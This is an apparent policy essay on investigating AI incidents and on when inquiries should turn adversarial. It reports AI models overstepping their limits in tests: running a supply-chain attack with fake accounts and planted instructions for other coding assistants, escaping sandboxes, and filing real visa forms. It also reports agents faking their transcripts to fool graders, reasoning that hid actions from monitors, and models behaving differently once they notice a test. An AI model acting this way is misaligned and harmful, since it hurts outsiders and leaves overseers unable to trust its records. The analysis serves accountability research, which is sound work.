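In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that today's AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, so laws that require intent could leave nobody liable for the harm the systems cause. They would instead judge what the systems do by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use the systems to those standards.

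This is a good way to decide who should pay. It also means that a developer can't defend itself by showing that the model acted on its own initiative. But it would be a poor trigger for adversarial investigation, because a lack of reasonable care is ordinary negligence, which is too common.

Objective standards do not help an investigator who has a suspicious log and needs to know whether the agent had a reason to falsify it. The counterfactual test does, even if no court ever adopts it. Using the test conflicts with Ayres and Balkin's position only if someone infers from "the agent's behaviour was organised towards this outcome" that the people involved are not responsible.

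### The July 2026 test in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month as the Hugging Face intrusion. It was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack by asking it to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

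In the worst run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software to reach the people who use it. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the attack looks like a mistake of fact. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

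Such a mistake is sometimes easy to excuse. Anthropic describes several incidents in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In those cases, the false belief came from people. AISI needed to find out where Mythos 5's false belief came from and whether it made any difference.

### Replaying the attack

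Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), all at AISI, replayed the attack with changed facts in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then made up to 16 further edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

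The researchers let the model resume its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. An AI simulator without internet access made up the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the real maintainer. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16. In separate trials, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

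After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparation as well as execution. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25. These samples are small, and three of 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 31%. Even so, if a reasonable belief that the maintainer was fictional had caused the attack, 16 corrections should have made it less likely.

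Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which a model first settles on a plan and then adopts a belief that permits it. They listed 15 types of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in about 90% of answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one too. Another was that the dates were in 2026, even though Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

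The investigators also repeated their questions after each turn of the replays that had all 16 edits. As the attack went on, the model stated increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. But in 18 of the 25 replays, the new information it received suggested that the maintainer was real, according to Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, which the investigators used as a grader.

This is good evidence that the attack did not depend on whether the victim was real, but weaker evidence about the attack's purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test would require a replay in which the model already had the flag, or an authorised way to get it. If the attack then stopped, getting the flag was the purpose and harming the maintainer was a side effect. The published experiments do not include that replay.

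The model was probably trying to finish its task. Järviniemi and colleagues think so too, though they call the question difficult to analyse. This explanation is less certain because the model continued its attack even when one of the 16 edits added a note that this line of attack would not lead to the flag. Over the course of the replays, it also stated increasingly often that attacking would help.

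A human suspect who knew that a real person would be hurt and went ahead anyway would come close to the "knowledge" grade of intent. Mythos 5's answers and attacks came from separate trials, so they don't establish that it had this knowledge when it attacked. Across the models in the study, between 11% and 57% of the replays in which a model attacked contained any written reasoning about harm, so a model that answers correctly when asked may never raise the question while working.

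### Other models, and models that notice the test

Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their behaviour. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

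Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an authorised target and some outsiders whom the model could attack instead. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not go through with an attack, they also recorded the main explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
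|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
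| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score of zero, but an investigator should interpret the two scores differently. A model that held back because it could not open an email account may attack once it can. If the stated reasons are accurate, removing that obstacle would change GPT-5.5's behaviour but not Opus 5.5's. An investigator could test this by removing the obstacle and running both models again.

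The figures for the newer models are hard to interpret because a model can notice that it is being tested, which may make it attack more or less. A model that believes the whole environment is fake may attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet. A model that suspects its conduct is being examined may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often.

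Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the later models' better results to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether later models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Anthropic called the original behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

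Both institutions have a stake in the conclusions. Anthropic sells the later models and would benefit if people believed training had fixed the problem. AISI chose to leave internet access on, and its study covers only the model's contribution to the incident; it has published its changes to test security separately. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which is the right remedy in both cases.

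### Duller explanations

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from within AISI, warns against reading too much into such results. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This thrilled researchers, who were also very attached to their animals.

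The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had started out hopeful, then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed the trainers unknowingly cueing the right signs. Nim may have learned only that signing a lot brought food. Nobody had designed a study that could rule out this more mundane explanation, because nobody had spelled it out in advance.

AISI's replays avoid several of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues describe, because AISI reports rates instead of anecdotes, varies the facts systematically and compares several models. But the results could still have a more mundane explanation than motivated reasoning. Every edited summary kept the model's own plan, which included the attack among its next steps, and a model that tends to continue any plan it is given would also ignore most corrections. The instructions also told the model not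 to give up if its first approach failed, which may have encouraged it to persist.

A replay with the same facts but without the plan would help to distinguish persistence from motivated reasoning. If the attacks stopped, persistence would be the better explanation. But persistence cannot easily explain why the bad arguments all supported the same conclusion, so motivated reasoning is still somewhat more likely.

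Evidence from ordinary use has different weaknesses. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They counted 698 incidents, including only reports that scored at least five out of nine on their scale of evidence. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

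Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as misaligned behaviour combined with concealment, but their 698 cases include "scheming-related" ones that may involve only one of the two. For example, a coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes the wrong files can be counted even if it hides nothing. The sample also depends on what users choose to post, and people can doctor screenshots.

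The paper's distinction is still useful to an inquiry if investigators ask whom the model was hiding something from. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to deceive the maintainer, which fits the paper's category of strategic deception. But deceiving an outsider does not show that the model also hid its actions from the people running the test, who could read its plans in its reasoning. Investigators have much more reason to distrust an agent's log if the agent has rewritten it.

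When the evidence fits a misunderstanding as well as a hidden aim, the sensible default is to assume a misunderstanding, because misread instructions are probably far more common than hidden aims. The default can change for a particular model once replays show that it tends to do the same thing under many conditions.

### What "adversarial" means for a model

When applied to a model, "adversarial" describes only how investigators treat the evidence. They no longer accept the model's records and explanations without checking them against sources that the model could not have altered. The investigation is not a punishment, and if the developer also restricts the model or switches it off, that is a precaution, like grounding an aircraft type after a crash.

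AISI discovered its incident through independent evidence of this kind. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Someone who read only the model's account of what it was doing would have found a story about personas in an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in one of the company's own incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

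Even a model's written reasoning may not be entirely its own, because developers sometimes supply only a summary written by another model. In the replays, 15% to 45% of transcripts with summarised reasoning, depending on the model, contained refusals to continue with the task. The original July transcript did too. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the summarising model, and they used the full reasoning for their main analysis. An investigator who attributed the refusals to Mythos 5 might report that it had objected to the attack.

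They also used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, even though it was one of the models they were studying. Wijk and colleagues had the same conflict with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Investigators' access matters as much as their method. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its other incidents covers transcripts from outside the period of those incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. OpenAI gave its outside investigators a fixed period to examine, which is a poor arrangement if the model may have begun misbehaving earlier.

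Because this kind of scrutiny involves accusing nobody, a mistaken suspicion does little harm, so the threshold for starting it can be low. Investigators could reasonably check a model's records this way from the first day of any serious incident, while still interviewing its developers without blame.

Further checks cannot establish with certainty why the original attack happened. Replays measure how the model tends to behave, and Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of AISI's 43 original runs, so chance played some part. The model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions. All the replays concerned hacking tests, which may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in an office or a hospital. Nor can an attack rate establish whether Mythos 5 has subjective experience.

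Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning arrives at whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They could not test this because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. Testing it will require Anthropic's training records and the co-operation of the staff who designed the training. Unlike the model, those staff may have reasons to worry about what they say.

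## Triggers that work when intent cannot be assigned

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital emails a list of patients to a stranger. The email would look the same whether the developer set the agent up to send data to that address, a user posed as a doctor and talked it into sending the list, the model learned in training to satisfy whoever asks, or the agent picked the wrong contact from an address book.

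The email is equally likely under all four explanations, so it can't help an investigator choose between them. The agent's configuration, the user's conversation, the model's training records and the developer's internal messages could, but the hospital has none of these. The developer holds most of them and the user may hold the rest. If both hand over everything, the inquiry can stay co-operative. Otherwise, the investigator needs a subpoena or a search. A rule that allows those only once somebody's intent looks likely may never allow them, because the evidence of intent may be in the records the investigator is trying to get.

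*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, describes the same circle in reporting law, where a developer's duty to report can depend on facts that only a report would reveal.

A conduct trigger avoids the circularity by relying on something an outsider can observe, such as an altered log. Two of the five candidate triggers below, severity and an expired deadline, do not concern conduct, but they also require no finding about intent. The scheme is a proposal assembled from tax, aviation, court and incident-reporting rules, and no existing regime appears to use all five triggers together to turn a safety review into an adversarial investigation.

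### Altered or missing records

Missing logs are weaker evidence of guilt than they seem. OpenAI's responders wiped machines for good reasons. Its AI agents also faked parts of their own transcripts, so an agent rather than a person may have tampered with the records.

In American civil cases, a judge can remedy the loss of electronic records without finding that anyone intended it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have kept the records, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and cannot replace them. The judge may then order whatever is necessary to cure the harm to the other side. The judge may tell a jury to assume the missing records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The federal crime of destroying records to obstruct an investigation, section 1519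 of Title 18, also requires intent.

An AI inquiry could adopt the first half of that rule. Any unexplained loss of records would start a forensic check and a search for copies that the developer, the user and the agent could not edit, such as the victim's server logs. The inquiry would turn adversarial towards whoever controlled the records only if the records disappeared after a preservation order and no emergency explained the loss.

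A company could avoid this trigger by keeping fewer logs or by letting them expire after a week. The trigger therefore needs a list of records that developers must keep, so that a log nobody made counts as missing. An employee with a grudge could also delete a log to expose the employer to subpoenas, which is a good reason to look for copies before suspecting anyone.

### False answers and refused access

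For this trigger, an answer is false if an independent record contradicts it on a point that matters. Investigators don't need to decide yet whether the speaker lied. Engineers misremember dates and managers repeat what their staff told them, so investigators should show the person the record and ask again. If the person promptly corrects the answer, it shouldn't count toward the trigger.

A refusal to provide information is easy to observe, but the reason for it is harder to determine. A company may owe its customers privacy, or fear exposing a security flaw before it has a fix. In the United States, individuals have a constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, but companies do not. An engineer's silence should therefore never be a trigger, although the employer's refusal to produce its logs can be.

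In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not released the logs the office requested and had not fully answered most of its questions. One unanswered question was how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. Such a letter has no legal force. If failing to comply with one were enough to trigger an adversarial investigation, any politician could start one by writing to a company. The trigger should count only failures to comply with specific requests that investigators have the authority to make.

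A developer can also avoid having to refuse a question by negotiating the inquiry's scope beforehand, so excluding a central question from the scope should count as refusing to answer it. OpenAI never had to decline a question from METR and Redwood Research about how it responded to early warnings, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remained "an open question."

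The first response should be a compulsory demand for the withheld item and nothing else. A company that complies can go back to co-operating. Each request needs a due date, since a company can otherwise say "we're still looking" for months.

### Severity

A power cut that a model causes through a configuration error is as severe as one that somebody ordered, so severity is not evidence of wrongdoing. It does mean that an adversarial investigation is justified at a lower probability of wrongdoing, because letting a culprit escape would do more harm. Severity alone should be enough to start preserving evidence and bring in an outside investigator, but not to issue subpoenas aimed at suspects.

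The same trigger misses serious misconduct that happens to fail. Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project did no real-world harm, but a person who had done the same thing would have been a poor candidate for leniency.

Developers often provide the first estimate of the harm and can keep it low by treating each affected customer as a separate small incident. European rules prevent this in finance by making firms add up related incidents that share a root cause. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same for AI. It gives the example of a breach affecting 10,000 users, which could cause documented psychological harm and still fall far short of California's high thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

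### Recurrence after a warning

Once a company has a written warning that agents can escape from its tests, investigators can ask what it did next without working out what anyone was thinking. A repeat incident after a warning is a good sign of neglect, but using it as a trigger requires a definition of what counts as the same incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this definition among the unsolved problems of AI incident governance.

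OpenAI's agents regained internet access through a different flaw within days of the repair in early July. This second escape counts as a repeat if incidents are matched by outcome, here agents in hacking tests reaching the internet, but not if they are matched by software flaw. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a technical, capability or contextual cause within a set period. This is useful for spotting patterns, but "contextual" is broad enough to make almost any developer a repeat offender. An adversarial trigger would be safer if it required the same safeguard to fail during the same kind of activity, after the company had had reasonable time to repair it.

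Companies that look for incidents find more of them. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified three incidents, involving six runs. A competitor that reviewed nothing would have had no warning, and therefore no recurrence, on record. To avoid rewarding companies for not looking, the trigger should also count warnings from outsiders and from published incidents at other companies. Incidents that a company finds in its own records should not count as repeats if they happened before the warning.

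When the trigger is met, the company should have to explain what it did about the warning and produce the documents. Its engineers can remain safety witnesses, because the evidence so far concerns how the company handled the warning rather than what any one of them did.

### Attribution unresolved at a deadline

The last candidate trigger applies when a fixed period ends and nobody knows whether the act came from the developer, its staff, a user, an outsider or the model. Missing that deadline is evidence that the present methods aren't working, not that anybody did wrong. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts works the same way, and its short limit is tolerable because pausing a test does little harm.

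An investigation needs much longer. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and a shorter deadline would turn difficult cases into accusations. Sixty days, the longest interval the IRS allows between its fraud-development discussions, is a reasonable starting point, but there is no evidence that it suits AI inquiries.

A deadline also encourages a guilty developer to offer a scapegoat. If the developer identifies a suspicious user on day 58, it might avoid the review on day 60. An attribution from an interested party should therefore not stop the clock unless independent evidence supports it. The deadline also tempts investigators to work slowly, because they can get subpoenas once it passes.

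For both reasons, the deadline should start a review by someone who works for neither the developer nor the investigators. The reviewer could extend the period, compel a particular record, or close the question as unresolved. Closing it as unresolved has to be a real option, as it was for EgyptAir 990, where the safety board finished its work without establishing a motive.

The table shows how each trigger could arise for the developer, the user and the model.

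| Trigger | Developer | User | Model | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or missing records | Staff delete logs after an order to keep them | A user wipes a device or chat history | An agent fakes entries in its transcript | Find copies that none of them could edit |
| False answers or refused access | The company withholds logs it must produce | A user denies a prompt that the logs contain | The model's explanation contradicts its recorded actions | Compel the missing item, or check the model's account independently |
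| Severity | Grave harm | The same harm | The same harm | Preserve records and appoint an outside investigator |
| Recurrence after a warning | A known safeguard fails again, unrepaired | A suspended user resumes the same misuse from a new account | The same behaviour returns after retraining | Ask what happened after the warning |
| Unresolved at a deadline | The company has the deciding evidence | Nobody can identify the user | Nobody can rerun the model | Independent review |

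The severity row is identical across all three parties, which is why severity cannot help to choose a suspect.

### California's "deceptive techniques" clause

The nearest enacted rule is in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, which requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or after the developer loses control of the model. The fourth applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert" safeguards or oversight. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

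The clause triggers a report but doesn't change how anyone investigates. The report is usually due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's emergency office takes these reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the statute exempts them from public records requests, according to the copy on Counsel Stack.

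SB 53's clause doesn't require proof that the developer or a user intended anything, but the words "deceptive" and "to subvert" still raise the question of whether the model had intent. Arnold and Llerena remark that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on an agent's "intentions".

In the Hugging Face case, whether the clause applies could depend on how it is read. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that OpenAI was not actually running. If the clause concerns what a model is trying to do, their attempt probably counts. If it concerns effects, the attempt does not count because there was no grader to subvert, and the argument has to rest on the faked transcript entries, which did put false information into OpenAI's records. The clause also covers only deception of the developer, so it would probably not cover Mythos 5's creation of fake accounts to pressure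 a stranger during a test run by a government body.

A trigger based on conduct could require a report whenever a model's action makes a log, monitor or evaluator show something false. It would also catch some ordinary software bugs, which is acceptable when it leads only to a short report, but it would be far too broad as grounds for a subpoena.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold

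Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither, as quoted, said which part of the threshold the intrusion failed to meet.

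KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, arguing that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking within a controlled environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

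The more likely obstacle is the requirement of greater catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. The law associates catastrophe with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. At Hugging Face, no one was injured and the financial loss was limited. Still, an official could reasonably have found the requirement met, because the clause covers incidents that demonstrate a greater risk even if no catastrophe occurred. Hundreds of agents co-operating in a break-in arguably demonstrate that risk.

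Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their evidence about the faked transcripts. In July, Arnold and Llerena could still write that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The later evidence makes the deception element easier to meet but does little to establish the catastrophic-risk element.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena would let deception or loss of control be enough for a report without requiring either. They suggest reporting whatever is most likely to change the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. That advice also suits inquiry triggers, because five separate triggers, any one of which can start a limited step, are harder to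 evade than one clause whose elements must all be present.

### Severity criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from several countries, and assess them against the regulations in force in April 2026. The criteria sort incidents into three classes: escalate, alert or discard. A few events, including the theft of model weights and a developer losing control of an AI system, are escalated immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. Others are escalated if the harm is severe and containing it requires international co-ordination. Near misses can lead to an alert.

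They considered including intent but rejected it because, they write, it is "rarely determinable at triage" and the decision to escalate does not require it. They cite the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

Leaving out intent makes sense when the criteria trigger international help, because countries need to contain a dangerous model whoever is responsible. The criteria overlap with the severity and recurrence triggers, but they omit altered records, refused access and missed deadlines because they were not meant to identify a suspect.

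Two of the ten incidents used to test the criteria show what they leave out. In one, a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model. The case resulted in an alert. A deadline trigger would also send it to a reviewer who could compel a hosting company to name the operator. In the other, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework discarded that case because AI was a possible means of detection rather than a cause. An adversarial investigator would want to know who saw the flag and what they decided.

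The test was fairly easy, because Gomez and colleagues applied their own framework using their own judgement. They escalated five of the ten incidents. Their account of one case is also hard to follow. Grok, an AI chatbot, was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Gomez and colleagues report that counting the images together took the case past the severity threshold of level 4 out of 5, but also that it reached only level 3 in any single category of harm. An assessor with that much latitude could choose whichever answer suited them, so a severity trigger needs a scale that two people can apply with the same result.

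They also observe that developers have the best view of most hazards and the least incentive to report them. Severity and recurrence triggers both depend on that reporting unless outsiders can supply the harm estimates and warnings.

### The visa applications

The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 are a good test of the five triggers because no person seems to have meant to file them. A model under test submitted one in May and 19 in August through the public form on the State Department's website, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). A department official told them that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic found the filings in late September and told the department on 8 October.

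The practice form's failure to load explains why the model had nothing to fill in, but not why it used the live site instead. Its instructions may have had a gap, or training may have taught it to finish tasks by any available route. In the related test, where the model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, the developer had barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

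The trigger for missing records would not apply to the visa filings. Nothing public suggests that anyone altered the records, and the State Department has its own copies of the 20 applications, so investigators can check Anthropic's count independently.

The refused-access trigger would probably not apply either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, but the company says it notified every agency and briefed the White House. The unanswered question from Casar's office, about models acting outside their containers, might cover the visa filings. But if Anthropic found the filings when it says it did, an answer before late September could not have included them.

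Severity would not justify any change on these facts. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the filings might at most warrant an alert as a near miss.

Recurrence is the hardest trigger to judge. The May filing does not count as a warning, because nobody noticed it until September. But on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had given its models live internet access during hacking tests that were supposed to be isolated, and 19 visa applications followed in August. August was a repeat if the failure is defined as a model under test acting on a real organisation's systems, but the visa filings look like a different problem if it is defined more narrowly as a supposedly isolated machine being online, since the agents had gone from a practice form to a public website. Anthropic may also have had only days to react. The narrower definition seems fairer, but it would still be reasonable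 to ask what the company checked in August and why those checks did not reveal the filings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

The result of the deadline trigger depends on when the clock starts. A sixty-day deadline counted from the May filing would have passed before anybody knew about the filing. If the sixty days had started at discovery in late September, they would have ended in late November, and a reviewer could then have asked for the instructions and transcripts if nobody had yet explained the model's choice. Starting the clock at discovery is fairer, provided investigators can check the date of discovery.

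On the public facts, the five triggers would lead to some questions and perhaps a review, but no adversarial investigation. The White House's Super Intelligence Force was harsher, calling the events an "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", although fraud ordinarily requires an intention to deceive and nobody had established one. The task force demanded immediate disclosure and ordered co-operation with law enforcement, but it specified no penalty for failing to do either.

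Officials were angry partly about the delay, and the Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable". None of the five triggers specifically covers late reporting. A simple remedy would be to treat failure to report an incident within a fixed number of days of discovering it as refused access, since the dates of discovery and reporting are usually easy to establish.

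### Opening a track against one party

An inquiry can become adversarial towards some people while remaining a safety review for others. American federal prosecutors already distinguish between targets (whom substantial evidence links to a crime), subjects (whose conduct falls within the investigation) and ordinary witnesses, and can reclassify people as the evidence changes. After an AI incident, investigators could likewise open an adversarial investigation of a user who told an agent to attack a water utility, while the developer's engineers kept explaining to the safety team why the safeguards had failed.

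The most useful division may be between the developer and its engineers. If a company ignored repeated warnings, it can become the suspect while its engineers remain witnesses. This is awkward in practice because the company often chooses and pays for the lawyer who accompanies an engineer.

The main danger is investigating the wrong party. Suppose that out of 100 similar incidents, a user is to blame in 50, the developer in 30 and nobody in 20. An investigator who always opens an adversarial investigation against the user will be right half the time. In 20 cases, an innocent user is investigated over an accident. In the other 30, the user is also innocent, while the developer is still helping the safety team and learns early what interests the team.

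The developer's control of the logs makes this worse. Suppose a log showing that the user asked for the harmful act would turn up in 90% of the cases where the user is to blame and, through coincidence or misreading, in 5% of the rest. If the log comes from an independent source, it raises the probability that the user is to blame from 50% to about 95%. Now suppose the developer supplied it, and that a guilty developer would produce such a log, by selection or forgery, in 60% of cases. The probability that the user is to blame then rises only to about 70%, and the probability that the developer is to blame falls from 30% to 28%, so the log does almost nothing to clear the developer.

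An adversarial track against one party should therefore rest on at least one piece of evidence that no other possible culprit controls. Investigators should keep preserving evidence from every party, because their first choice of suspect may be wrong and another party may hold the logs needed to correct the mistake. They should also regularly check whether the evidence still points to the same party.

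An inquiry should never close its questions about the developer and the user just because it finds that the model caused the incident. That finding can be true without settling what the developer knew or what the user asked for, and everybody is tempted to blame the model.

Investigators who have opened a track against a user must also be careful about what they tell the developer's staff. In Nicholas Tweel's tax case, a truthful answer invalidated his consent because it hid the criminal purpose of an audit. Engineers who are still witnesses may become suspects later, and an investigator who assures them otherwise risks invalidating their consent too. Once engineers know they could become suspects, they will want to know what happens to the statements they have already given.

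## Protecting what people tell the safety investigators

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells safety investigators that she ignored an alert because her manager told her to, and that his instruction is in a chat on the company's servers. If the inquiry later turns adversarial, how much her honesty harms her will depend on how the law protects her statement. There are four kinds of protection, and each forbids something different, though people tend to call them all "confidentiality".

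Strict confidentiality keeps the statement from prosecutors, so they will learn of the chat only if they find it themselves. If the statement is merely inadmissible, prosecutors may read it, obtain the chat and show the chat to a jury. Under use and derivative-use immunity, prosecutors may not use the statement against her, or the chat if her statement led them to it. The immunity covers only her, so they can still pursue her manager. If she told the company's lawyer instead, lawyer–client privilege lets the company decide whether to disclose what she said.

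| | What it forbids | Who holds it | Who can lift it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Showing the statement to outsiders | The safety body, for the witness's benefit | A court or another authority named in law | Police can put the same questions to the witness |
| Inadmissibility | Offering the statement as evidence in court | Usually the party it would hurt | Usually that party, by not objecting | Investigators can follow up leads from it |
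| Immunity from use and derivative use | Prosecuting the witness with the statement or anything found through it | The witness | The witness | Prosecution on independent evidence, or for lying |
| Lawyer–client privilege | Forcing anyone to reveal what client and lawyer said | The client, usually the company | The company's current management | Anyone can ask the employee about the underlying facts |

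### Article 14 and the Shoreham film

Article 14 of the European Union's air-accident regulation keeps witness statements confidential by reserving them for safety purposes. It gives the same protection to any record revealing who gave evidence and to the investigators' own notes and drafts.

Article 14 forbids "use" as well as disclosure, but it has no explicit rule for evidence found through a statement. This causes a problem when investigators suspect unlawful interference and have to alert the authorities under Article 12(2). An investigator who hears a confession must report the suspicion but hold back the confession. The investigator may be able to say only that sabotage is suspected, because suggesting that the authorities check Tuesday's maintenance records would pass on the substance of what the witness said.

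A court can lift the protection if the benefits outweigh the harm to safety investigations, but it may disclose only what is strictly necessary. Member states may narrow the cases in which a court can lift it.

The High Court in London applied the test after a vintage Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during the Shoreham air show in August 2015, killing 11 people. The police asked for film from the cockpit cameras, the surviving pilot's statements to the air-accident investigators, and the results of the investigators' tests. In 2016 the court released the film but refused to release the rest.

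The film would have existed without an investigation, because the cameras were there for leisure and private commercial purposes, but the statements existed only because investigators had asked for them. The judges thought releasing the statements would plainly discourage later witnesses from speaking freely. The prosecution went ahead without the statements, and a jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019.

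An AI inquiry could adopt this distinction with little change. Agents' logs, monitoring alerts and staff chats exist before the inquiry begins, so an adversarial investigator should be able to get them. What an engineer tells a safety investigator about those records should stay protected. Under this rule, prosecutors could get the manager's instruction from the company's servers rather than from the engineer.

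The balancing test's weakness is that prosecutors most need statements containing information they can't get elsewhere, which are also the statements witnesses are least likely to give without protection. The engineer cannot know at the interview how a judge will weigh the two interests three years later. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a case about attorney-client privilege, the US Supreme Court wrote that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". That seems too harsh for Article 14, given that the Shoreham pilot's statements stayed protected in a case with 11 deaths and strong public interest. But an AI statute would reassure witnesses more if it barred courts from releasing a truthful statement for use against the person who made it.

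### What American law protects

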